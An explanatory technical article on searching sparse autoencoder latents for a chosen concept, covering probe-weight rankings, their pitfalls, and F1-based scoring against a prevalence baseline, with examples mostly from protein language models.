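# Finding the latents of a sparse autoencoder that match a chosen concept, using classifier weights and F-scores

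## Sparse autoencoders and the search for a known concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger model. The SAE rewrites that activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero on any one input. Each place in the list is a latent. Researchers care about latents because many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a binding site in a protein, while the larger model's own units do so much less often.

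An SAE has a long list of latents, and none of them comes labeled. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with more than 10,000 latents on each layer of ESM-2, a small protein language model whose layers are only 320 numbers wide. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses an SAE with 131,072 latents, of which 130,246 were active on at least one word of its corpus. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the language model GPT-4.

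Researchers often have a single concept in mind and examples labeled for it, such as whether a text is French, whether a noun is plural, or whether an antibody uses a particular gene. In a targeted search, they use these labels to look for latents that carry the concept, if any do. In unsupervised discovery, they instead start from the latents and work out what each one responds to.

### Activations, and the trouble with single neurons

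Most current language models, for both text and proteins, are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, in a protein, single amino acids) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to this vector the outputs of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation vector. An SAE takes as input either an activation vector or the output of a single component.

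Looking for a concept in a single neuron, which is one coordinate of the vector, usually works badly because neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

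A popular explanation is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this account, a model stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions, along directions that are almost perpendicular. When one property is present, several others then also appear to be weakly present, which causes little error as long as few properties occur together.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition, in which a model stores two properties in a single number. The properties, f₁ and f₂, are independent, and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The model stores h = f₁ − f₂, so a positive h means that the first property is present and a negative h means that the second is. This method fails only when both properties are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p²,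 or for one input in ten thousand at p = 0.01.

The decoder in this example is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂. This decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each property's variance, or about 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder explains exactly half of the variance, however rare the properties are. So a linear classifier on the raw activations can score poorly on a property that the model stores.

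Superposition may not fully explain polysemantic neurons. Barez and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about large language models, not an established fact, and Shi and colleagues show that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. For example, if two properties are stored along the perpendicular axes of two neurons and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties, even though the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Either way, someone searching for a concept is looking for a direction in activation space, which need not coincide with any neuron.

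### What the autoencoder computes

Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, write the SAE as two equations:

z = g(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector. The encoder multiplies it by the weight matrix W_enc, adds the bias b_enc and applies ReLU. The function g then keeps a few of the results and sets the rest to zero, which gives z, the list of latent activations. The decoder uses z to compute x̂, an approximation of x. In the SAE the team used for most of its concept searches, z is 32 times as long as x.

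Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², small on average over a very large number of activation vectors, and it uses no labels. Without a limit on the number of active latents, training would be pointless, because a list of latents 32 times as long as x can hold a copy of x in many uninformative ways.

Earlier SAEs imposed the limit by adding a term to the loss, λ‖z‖₁, which penalises the total size of the activations. They did not penalise the number of active latents directly because that count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. The λ‖z‖₁ penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero, including those that should be large.

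TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues scaled up, drop the penalty, so their loss is the reconstruction error alone. Their g keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the values 0.2, 3.1, 0, 1.4 and 0.9 become 0, 3.1, 0, 1.4 and 0. The researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing k instead of tuning λ. Haque and colleagues use k = 32.

The hard cut-off removes many weak activations, which helps when the next step treats each latent as on or off. It also makes a latent's activation depend on how strong the other latents are on the same token. The 0.9 in the example would have been kept on a token where fewer latents were strong. JumpReLU SAEs, another variant that Barez and colleagues describe, instead give each latent its own learned threshold.

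Writing the decoder out as a sum shows what a latent consists of:

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The number zᵢ is the activation of latent i, and it changes from token to token. The vector dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, which is column i of W_dec. It has as many entries as x and stays fixed after training. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, stress the need to consider both a latent's encoder weights, which determine which inputs activate it, and its decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the activations when it is active. Either can be interpretable without the other.

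Latents seem to be better units than neurons. Simon and Zou compared the two against 433 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. At most 46 neurons per layer clearly matched a concept, together covering 15 concepts, compared with up to 2,548 latents per layer covering 143. There were about 32 times as many latents as neurons, which must account for part of the gap. But when they trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, none of its latents matched these concepts, so having more units is not enough by itself to produce matches.

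An SAE never reconstructs a model's activations perfectly, so if no latent matches a concept, the model may still represent it in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some latents also go dead during training, meaning they stop activating on any input. Up to 90% of latents went dead in runs without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the largest SAE trained with them.

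### Labels for tokens and labels for sequences

Some concepts apply to single tokens. Haque and colleagues label every amino acid in an antibody as lying in one of six binding loops or outside them, which makes seven classes. Each token's latent activations and label then form one training example.

Language models often split a word into several pieces, but grammatical labels apply to whole words. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* therefore merges the activations of the pieces into one vector per word. It notes that plain averaging could dilute the piece that carries the category with pieces that only continue the word.

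Other concepts apply to a whole sequence, such as the language of a text. The label can also be a number, such as the melting temperature of nanobodies (small antibody fragments) in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*. Numerical labels call for regression instead of the classification used for yes/no labels.

An SAE still produces one list of activations per token, so the researcher has to pool them by reducing each latent's activations over the sequence to a single number. For example, a latent might have the activations 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 2, 0 over eight tokens, where aₛ is its activation at position s of S.

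| Pooling rule | Formula | Result | What the number hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/S) Σ aₛ | 1 | a brief strong response in a long sequence |
| Maximum | max aₛ | 6 | repeated or weaker responses |
| Last position | a_S | 0 | any response earlier in the sequence |
| Mean of non-zero values | Σ aₛ / number of aₛ > 0 | 4 | how often the latent was active |
| Sum | Σ aₛ | 8 | the length of the sequence |

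*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests the first three, along with a weighted sum whose weights come from a softmax over the positions. In a model that processes text from left to right, the last position is the only one where attention can have gathered information from the entire text, which is a reason to use it despite the zero in the table. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) uses the last position in most of its experiments because most probing studies do.

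Direct comparisons show small differences. *AbsTopK* (2025) finds the mean slightly better than the maximum across 35 yes/no text tasks. *Latent Terms* (2026) finds the sum slightly but consistently better than the maximum in document retrieval, probably because the maximum ignores repeated weaker activations.

The choice of how to average activations may matter more for a concept that appears in only a few places. When Haque and colleagues train their classifier on antibody genes, they average only the non-zero activations, so that the zeros in a long sequence don't dilute a short response. But they average over all positions when they test latents one at a time, so the two steps use different measures of the same latent.

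Pooling can also come before the SAE. *GOLF*, a framework for predicting which variants of the protein myocilin cause disease, averages the model's activation vectors over the protein and then encodes the average with the SAE. The result differs from an average of latents because ReLU and TopK are nonlinear. The averaged vector may also be quite unlike the single-token vectors that researchers usually train SAEs on.

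### The search in two stages

After pooling, the data form a table with one row per example, one column per latent and a column of labels. Haque and colleagues search this table in two stages.

They begin with a linear probe, in this case a logistic regression, which predicts the label from all the latents at once:

P(concept present) = σ(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and wᵢ is the probe weight of latent i. The team keeps the 500 latents with the largest positive weights.

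The next step tests each latent on this shortlist by itself. A threshold turns the latent's activation into an on/off signal, and an F1 score measures how well that signal agrees with the labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "on" examples that have the concept) and recall (the share of examples with the concept that are "on"). A detector that is always on gets a fairly high F1 when the concept is common, so a latent counts as a feature only if it beats that baseline by a fixed margin.

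The second stage exists because a latent's probe weight depends on all the other latents in the probe. Two latents that respond to the same thing may split the weight between them, and a latent that matches the concept poorly on its own can get a large weight because it offsets another latent's errors.

The shortlist is less essential, at least when there is enough computing power to test every latent. Gao and colleagues skipped it. For each of 61 labelled tasks, they fitted a separate logistic regression to each latent and recorded the best result.

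Testing latents one at a time can miss a concept that no single latent covers. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies two ways this happens. Several narrower latents may each cover part of the concept, or a general latent may not activate on cases where a more specific one does.

### Predicting the concept and moving the output

An F1 score is computed from activations and labels, so it doesn't measure a latent's effect on the model. Measuring that effect requires an intervention, such as steering or ablation. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αdᵢ, where α sets the strength. Ablation sets the latent's activation zᵢ to zero or to a reference value and leaves the rest unchanged. Liu and Deng note that setting it to zero amounts to subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the residual stream. This has no effect on inputs where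 the latent is already inactive, whereas steering can add the latent's direction on any input.

A search can therefore identify which latents predict the concept and which latents change the model's output. These may not be the same latents, because a latent can track a concept closely while the later layers make little use of its direction for that output.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a latent that reliably marks a certain class of detector events. Setting it to zero shifted the model's error in estimating a particle's direction by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents that are active equally often. Haque and colleagues similarly found that latents from their TopK SAE that predicted antibody genes well did not reliably steer the model.

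Someone who wants to control the model's output probably needs a different ranking of latents from the start, because neither the probe weight nor the F1 score uses that output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent an output score, which measures how well the latent's effect on the model's next-token probabilities agrees with the tokens its decoder direction favours. Discarding latents with low output scores made steering more successful.

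## Ranking latents by the weights of a linear classifier

A single linear probe can rank thousands of latents at once, so the first stage of the search takes little compute. But a latent's weight depends on the other latents and on how the researcher scales the activations and penalises large weights, as well as on how well the latent matches the concept.

### What a weight means

Logistic regression is easiest to read in terms of odds, meaning the probability P that the concept is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

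log(P / (1 − P)) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

If zᵢ rises by one unit and every other latent stays the same, the odds change by a factor of e^wᵢ. A weight of 0.7 therefore roughly doubles the odds, and a weight of −0.7 roughly halves them. Most problems with these rankings arise because latents rarely change one at a time.

The researcher fits the probe by minimising the log loss, which is the sum over the training examples of −log(the probability the probe gives to the correct label).

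When the label has more than two values, each latent gets one weight per class. For example, the seven-class probe that Haque and colleagues use for binding loops has seven weights for every latent. Adding the same number to all seven doesn't change any prediction, so only the differences between them affect the predictions. An L2 penalty (explained below) makes the seven weights sum to zero. A latent that responds only to the first loop will therefore usually have a positive weight for that loop and smaller negative weights for the other classes.

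"LR weights" in this work usually means logistic regression weights. LR could also stand for linear regression, which is the usual choice for numerical labels and minimises squared error instead of log loss.

Both kinds of probe need a penalty on large weights. An SAE often has more latents than the researcher has labelled examples, in which case many sets of weights fit the training labels perfectly. Sparse activations cause another problem in logistic regression. If a latent is active on only three training examples and all three have the concept, raising its weight always lowers the log loss. Without a penalty, the weight keeps growing indefinitely, and the latent reaches the top of the ranking based on only three examples.

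The two common penalties are:

L2: minimise C × (log loss) + ½ Σ wᵢ²

L1: minimise C × (log loss) + Σ |wᵢ|

C is the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a small C keeps the weights small. The L2 penalty shrinks all the weights but rarely makes one exactly zero, while the L1 penalty sets many of them to zero. Linear regression with an L2 penalty is called ridge regression. Its penalty is usually written as λ Σ wᵢ², so a large λ has the same effect as a small C.

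### From activations to a shortlist

After pooling, the researcher has to decide whether to rescale the latents. If a latent's activations are multiplied by 10, an unpenalised probe makes the same predictions with a weight one-tenth the size. The latent then ranks much lower, although its relation to the concept hasn't changed. A penalty complicates this because it discourages large weights, and a latent with small activations needs a large weight to have any effect.

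Min-max scaling maps each latent's activations onto the range from 0 to 1, while standardising divides them by their standard deviation. The two can give quite different rankings. Suppose every latent is either on or off and adds the same amount c to the log-odds when on. After min-max scaling, each has weight c. After standardising, a latent that is on for a share p of the examples has weight c√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5c if it is on half the time and about 0.1c if it is on for 1% of examples. Standardising therefore suits a search for one latent that covers most of the concept, while min-max scaling suits a search for latents that are rarely on but strongly indicate the concept. Haque and colleagues describe min-max scaling only for their later F1 stage, so their probe weights probably come from unscaled activations.

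The next step is to divide the proteins into training, validation and test sets. Many proteins are near-copies of one another. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the validation set, a probe can score well by detecting the protein family instead of the concept. Haque and colleagues clustered their antibodies using a threshold of 80% similarity across the binding loops, and assigned each whole cluster to a single set.

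The researcher then chooses C by cross-validation. They divide the training data into parts (folds), fit the probe on all but one fold, score it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each fold and each candidate value of C. Haque and colleagues used clustering to keep near-copies in the same set, but they formed their three folds by random shuffling, so near-copies could still land in different folds. A weakly penalised probe that memorises families then scores too well, and the chosen C is likely to be too large. With about 149,000 sequences the effect may be small, but forming the folds from whole clusters would avoid it.

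Finally, the researcher sorts the latents by weight and keeps the top of the list.

Keeping only positive weights, as Haque and colleagues do, discards some useful information. A latent with a negative weight may respond to a rival class, or to something that is usually absent when the concept is present. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, fitted linear probes to the latents of ESM-2 for several protein properties. In one probe for heat stability, the latent with the most negative weight activates on the amino acid glutamine, and biologists already knew that heat-stable proteins tend to have less of it. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* also finds latents that correlate with low melting temperatures and activate on exposed parts of the nanobody's framework.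 Such latents can suggest what to remove from a protein to make it more stable.

### Copies of a latent share its weight

Suppose that a latent z has mean zero and variance one and matches a numerical target perfectly, so that y = z. Suppose also that the SAE contains n identical copies of it. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. For any given total, the penalty is smallest when the copies have equal weights, so each gets the same weight w and the quantity to minimise is

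(1 − nw)² + λnw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − nw = λw, and so

w = 1/(n + λ)

With λ = 0.1, a single latent gets a weight of 0.91, two copies get 0.48 each, and ten copies get 0.10 each. The ten small weights add up to 0.99, so the duplication changes the ranking but barely affects the predictions.

In this pure case the copies would still rank above a single weaker latent for the same signal. They fall in the ranking when the target also depends on something else. Let y = 3z + v, where v is independent of z, also has variance one, and has one latent. Each copy of z now has weight 3/(n + λ), and the latent for v has weight 1/(1 + λ). With five copies and λ = 0.1, these weights are 0.59 and 0.91. The latent for v therefore ranks first, even though v accounts for only a tenth of the target's variance and each of the five copies matches the signal that accounts for the rest.

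By contrast, an L1 penalty depends only on the total weight of the copies. The best total is 1 − λ/2, and every way of dividing it into non-negative parts is equally good. A typical solver updates one weight at a time, so it puts all the weight on whichever copy it happens to reach first and leaves the others at zero.

Exact copies are probably rare in a trained SAE, but latents that activate on much the same examples cause a milder version of the same problem. L2 regularization splits the weight among them. With L1 regularization, the latent that keeps a nonzero weight may change from one sample of the data to the next. A latent with a weight of zero may therefore match the concept about as well as the top-ranked one.

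Feature splitting, by contrast, can give several latents large weights. If one latent covers French news and another covers French poetry, each is active where the other is inactive, so neither can replace the other. A probe can therefore find latents that testing one at a time would miss.

### Weight without any link to the concept

A latent can also get a large positive weight when it has no association with the concept. Suppose a text has two independent properties, s and d, each true half the time. The value of s is 1 if the text is French, and d is 1 if it is a legal document. Latent A responds to both properties, so A = s + d. Latent C responds to every text that is not a legal document, so C = 1 − d.

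| French (s) | Legal (d) | A = s + d | C = 1 − d | A + C − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is identical to s, so a linear regression without a penalty gives A and C a weight of 1 each and makes no mistakes. But C is active on half of the French texts and half of the others, so on its own it doesn't help predict whether a text is French. C gets its weight because it corrects A. When A equals 1, the text could be French or legal, and the value of C distinguishes the two.

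Neuroscientists met this problem before SAE researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) discusses studies that train a classifier on brain recordings and then treat the electrodes or brain regions with large weights as the ones involved in a task. In its simplest example, one channel records s + d, where d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records only d. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights of 1 and −1. Replacing d with 1 − d in the second channel, as in the table, makes its weight positive. In a targeted search, a shortlist of latents with positive weights would therefore leave out a latent for legal text but keep one for non-legal text.

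An irrelevant channel can even get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in their average on channel 1 but not on channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for channel 1 and 0.04 for channel 2. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

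The sign of a weight can also be misleading. Suppose the second latent in the French example is d + 0.2s, so that it responds mostly to legal text but also a little to French. Then s = 1.25 × (first latent) − 1.25 × (second latent), so the second latent gets a strongly negative weight even though it is slightly more active on French text.

### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to the direction of the model. A classifier is what they call a backward model, which computes the label from the measurements. A forward model computes the measurements from the label:

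x = a·s + noise

The vector a is the activation pattern of the signal. Each entry measures how strongly the signal appears in one channel, or here in one latent. This is much closer to what a researcher wants to know when looking for the latents that carry a concept.

For linear models there is a simple conversion. If Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the latents, w is the vector of probe weights and ŝ is the probe's output, then

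a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

In the French example, A has variance 1/2, C has variance 1/4 and their covariance is −1/4. With both weights equal to 1, the entry of Σₓw for A is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 and the entry for C is −1/4 + 1/4 = 0. Dividing these by the variance of s, 1/4, gives the pattern (1, 0), so the conversion correctly removes C.

Σₓw is the covariance of each latent with the probe's output. Haufe and colleagues point out that for ordinary least squares, replacing that output with the labels gives the same result. The activation pattern is then proportional to the covariance of each latent with the label, which a researcher can compute one latent at a time without fitting a probe.

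Weights and patterns give the same ranking only if the latents are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Haufe and colleagues say that real brain recordings hardly ever meet the first condition. SAE latents are unlikely to meet it either, because related latents tend to be active together. TopK also creates dependence between latents, since it keeps only a fixed number active and one can displace another.

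The weights are still valid for prediction. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who needs to know which parts of the brain a function depends on, with an engineer building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient, who needs the most accurate reading of the patient's intention. The engineer should keep a channel like C. Similarly, someone who wants the most accurate detector of French should keep a latent like it, but someone asking which latents represent French should leave it out. However, the activation pattern measures association, so a latent for some other property that usually accompanies the concept will also have a large entry.

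### Mean differences, correlations and k-sparse probes

For a yes/no concept, the simplest alternative to a probe is the mean difference, which is a latent's average activation on examples with the concept minus its average on the others. If a share π of the examples has the concept, a latent's covariance with the label is π(1 − π) times its mean difference. Since π is the same for every latent, the two scores rank the latents in the same order. Both scores depend on the scale of each latent's activations.

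Correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations of the latent and the label, so rescaling a latent doesn't change it. Latents that are rarely active get low correlations, even if they are active only on examples that have the concept. If half of the examples have the concept, a latent that is active on 2% of those and on none of the others has a correlation of 0.10. A lightly penalised logistic regression could rank the same latent near the top.

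The French example shows how the measures differ, and what the penalty does to the weights:

| Measure | Latent A | Latent C |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge weight, λ = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Ridge weight, λ = 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mean difference | 1.00 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0 |

C's weight shrinks faster than A's as the penalty grows. When λ is very large, ridge weights become almost proportional to the covariances, and the ranking approaches that of the activation pattern. The penalty strength therefore shifts the ranking between two measures of a latent's importance, as well as limiting overfitting. Cross-validation picks the strength that gives the best predictions, which may not be the best one for interpretation.

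A k-sparse probe limits the number of latents by allowing at most k non-zero weights. Gurnee and colleagues used such probes in 2023 to look for neurons in language models that respond to particular properties of text, and the same method works for latents. With k = 1, the method tests each latent alone, as Gao and colleagues did. Testing every combination quickly requires much more computation as k increases, since an SAE with 4,096 latents has about 8.4 million pairs. A common shortcut is to rank the latents by mean difference and fit a probe to the top k.

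The shortcut of first ranking latents by mean difference can change which ones are selected. In the French example, an exhaustive search with k = 2 returns A and C, because together they identify French perfectly. The shortcut would pass over C in favour of any latent with even a slight association with French. It may also fill all k places with copies of one latent, whereas an exhaustive search would select a different latent because a second copy doesn't improve the classifier.

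Including a latent like C in the shortlist does little harm, because the next stage tests each latent alone and C will fail. It is worse to leave out a good latent because it shares its weight with several others, since it will then never be tested. It therefore seems sensible to shortlist both the latents with the largest weights and those with the largest correlations, especially as correlations take almost no compute.

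### Probe weights in protein models

Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, measured how many latents a probe relies on for proteins with very little labelled data. They used six datasets of laboratory fitness measurements for many mutated versions of a protein, for example how brightly a fluorescent protein glows. For each dataset, they trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on a version of ESM-2 that they had fine-tuned on related proteins. They then fitted ridge regression to the mean latent activations of 8, 24, 96 or 384 variants.

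These probes did slightly better than probes on ESM-2's activations or on its output scores (logits), winning 58% of the comparisons. The differences are often small compared with the noise. With 24 randomly chosen variants of the fluorescent protein, the rank correlation between predicted and measured fitness was 0.38 ± 0.12 for latents, 0.26 ± 0.10 for the model's activations and 0.43 ± 0.03 for its logits. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares latents with raw activations on 113 text datasets and reports results less favourable to latents.

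Tsui and colleagues attribute the advantage of latents to the useful signal being concentrated in a few of them. As evidence, they report that the top 5% of the SAE probe's weights by size account for 38 ± 9% of the variance in the weights, compared with 28 ± 3% for the model's activations and 31 ± 17% for its logits. (The caption of their histogram gives 37%, 27% and 25%.) The 38% figure does not mean that these latents explain 38% of the differences in fitness.

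The evidence for concentration is weaker than it sounds. If the weights were random draws from a normal distribution, the top 5% would already hold about 28% of the variance, the same as for ESM-2's activations. The SAE's 38% is higher, but 5% of 4,096 is about 205 latents, and the remaining 62% is spread over the others. Ridge regression also gives a weight of exactly zero to any latent that never activates on the training sequences. Many latents may be inactive here, since every sequence in a dataset is a variant of the same protein. If half of the latents were inactive and the other weights were normally distributed, the top 5% would hold about 44%. So the measured 38% is compatible with no special concentration among the active latents.

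The order of the weights is probably also unstable at this scale. In most of the tests, Tsui and colleagues chose the penalty strength using 10% of the training sequences, which is two or three sequences when there are 24.

They nevertheless used the ranking to design new proteins. They took the latents with the largest weights of either sign, multiplied their activations by various factors, and used ESM-2 to turn the result into mutated sequences. They then used the probe to select the 50 sequences with the highest predicted fitness. This produced the best single design in five of the six datasets, although a neural network estimated the fitness in most of them. In the one dataset with laboratory measurements of every possible variant, the designs had an average fitness of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for random mutations, and the best designs scored 3.89 and 3.61. Since they used the probe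 both to rank the latents and to select the finished sequences, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the ranking.

Adams and colleagues had far more data and looked instead at what the top latents respond to. Their largest dataset has melting temperatures for 48,000 proteins. They also kept similar sequences apart more strictly than Haque and colleagues, with a threshold of 25% sequence identity for two of their four tasks. Probes on latents performed about as well as probes on ESM-2's activations, and somewhat better at predicting secondary structure, the local folding of the chain into shapes such as helices.

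Many of the latents with large weights make biological sense. In layer 16, the top five latents for helices activate almost only on helices. For proteins that belong in the cell's nucleus, Adams and colleagues found a latent in layer 28 that activates on a known nuclear localization signal, made up of two short stretches rich in lysine and arginine joined by a linker of variable length. If biologists had not known about this signal, the probe would have given them a good reason to look for it.

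In other cases the top latent only detects something correlated with the concept. The top latent for helices in layer 4 responds to the amino acid proline, which often sits at the ends of helices because it disrupts the bonds that hold them together. Adams and colleagues take this to mean that early layers have no general latent for helices, so the probe relies on a weak correlation. The probe for heat stability in layer 24 relies mostly on latents for single amino acids, which suggests that it measures little more than the protein's composition. One latent that helps predict whether a protein sits in a membrane activates on long runs of alanine, for reasons nobody has explained.

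Adams and colleagues chose which layers to discuss partly by how interpretable the latents were, so these examples are not a random sample. They warn against comparing weights between tasks, since each task has its own penalty strength.

Even a latent with a clear meaning and a large weight may cover very little of the concept. For example, one of the top latents for extracellular proteins (those that cells release) activates only on cuticle proteins, which support insect exoskeletons. It is a reliable sign that a protein is extracellular, but it misses every other kind of extracellular protein.

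## Scoring a single latent with precision, recall and F1

The second stage of the search separately measures the cuticle latent's precision (how reliable it is) and recall (how much of the concept it covers), which its probe weight doesn't show.

### Precision, recall and the choice of threshold

The researcher picks a threshold and counts the latent as on when its activation exceeds that threshold. Each example then falls into one of four groups. The latent is on for true positives (tp), which have the concept, and false positives (fp), which lack it. The latent is off for false negatives (fn), which have the concept, and true negatives (tn), which lack it.

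precision = tp / (tp + fp)

recall = tp / (tp + fn)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A latent with precision 1 and recall 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.55.

F1 gives precision and recall equal importance. The more general F-beta score has a parameter β that changes the balance:

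F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Values of β below 1 favour precision and values above 1 favour recall. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 texts are French, and that a researcher tests one latent at two thresholds:

| | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| French, latent on (tp) | 160 | 120 |
| Not French, latent on (fp) | 140 | 20 |
| French, latent off (fn) | 40 | 80 |
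| Not French, latent off (tn) | 660 | 780 |
| Precision | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| F0.5 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| F2 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The higher threshold is better by F1 and F0.5, and the lower one is better by F2. Accuracy, the share of all texts classified correctly, is a poor measure here because a latent that is never on would score 0.80.

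Lowering the threshold raises F1 only if the share of French texts among the texts it adds is more than half the current F1. This is because the denominator of F1 equals the number of French texts plus the number of texts where the latent is on. Each added text increases the denominator by 1, and increases the numerator by 2 if the text is French. Going from 0.5 to 0.2 adds 160 texts, of which 40 (25%) are French. That is less than half the current F1 of 0.71, so F1 falls.

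Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove the general version in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. If a classifier outputs accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 it can reach. That threshold is never above 0.5, and for a weak detector it is much lower. If the best possible F1 is 0.3, the detector should be on for any text with at least a 15% chance of being French. Most of a latent's detections may therefore be wrong at the threshold that maximises F1, which is a good reason to report precision and recall alongside the score.

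The effect of a threshold also depends on how the researcher scales the activations. Haque and colleagues use min-max scaling and then try thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. After this scaling, 0.5 means halfway between the latent's lowest and highest activation, so one extreme example can change the result. If a latent is usually at 5 on French text but reaches 100 on one odd document, its typical French activation becomes 0.05, and the latent counts as off for nearly all French text at all five thresholds.

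### The prevalence baseline

F1 changes if the researcher swaps the two classes, because the formula leaves out true negatives. At the 0.5 threshold, the latent in the table has an F1 of 0.71 as a detector of French. If "off" counts as detecting text that is not French, the same signal has an F1 of 0.94. The second score is higher because text that is not French is more common, and it is easy to get a high F1 for a common class.

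The prevalence baseline corrects for this. Let π be the share of examples that have the concept. A detector that is always on has precision π and recall 1, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Now take a latent that is unrelated to the concept and is on for a share q of the examples. Among the examples where it is on, a share π has the concept, so its precision is π. It is on for a share q of the examples with the concept, so its recall is q. This gives

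F1 = 2πq / (π + q)

The derivative with respect to q is 2π² / (π + q)², which is always positive, so an unrelated latent's expected score is highest when the latent is always on, and that score only equals the baseline. Lipton and colleagues prove the same result for any classifier that gives every example the same score. In a small sample, an unrelated latent can still beat the baseline by luck.

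In the earlier French example, latent C received its probe weight only because it corrected latent A, and comparing its F1 with the baseline rules it out. Half of the texts were French, and C was on for half of the French texts and half of the others, so its F1 is 0.5, below the baseline of 0.67.

A latent could beat the baseline by a tiny amount and still be useless, so Haque and colleagues call a latent a feature only if its F1 is more than 0.2 above the baseline at one or more of the five thresholds. They describe this cut-off as "somewhat arbitrary" and say that latents just below it probably still have a meaningful correlation with the concept.

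How strict the rule is depends heavily on how common the concept is:

| Share with the concept (π) | Baseline | Baseline + 0.2 | Precision needed if recall is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | impossible |

A latent can pass for a concept found in 1% of examples even if about seven in eight of the examples it activates on lack the concept, while even a perfect latent fails if the concept is found in two-thirds of examples or more. The margin of 0.2 is about a fifth of the distance between the baseline and 1 when π is 0.01, and three-fifths of it when π is 0.5. One fix would be to require a fixed fraction of that distance instead.

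The rule also rejects latent A, which responds to both French and legal texts. At a low threshold, A is on for all of the French texts and half of the others. Its F1 is 0.80, which is above the baseline of 0.67 but below the required 0.87. A and C together identify French perfectly, yet neither counts as a feature. Finding no features for a concept therefore doesn't show that the SAE has lost it, especially if the probe on all the latents does well.

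### Matching latents to protein annotations

Haque and colleagues adapted their F1 stage from *InterPLM*, in which Simon and Zou tested every latent against every concept without first shortlisting latents with a probe. Simon and Zou used ESM-2-8M, the smallest ESM-2 model, which has six layers.

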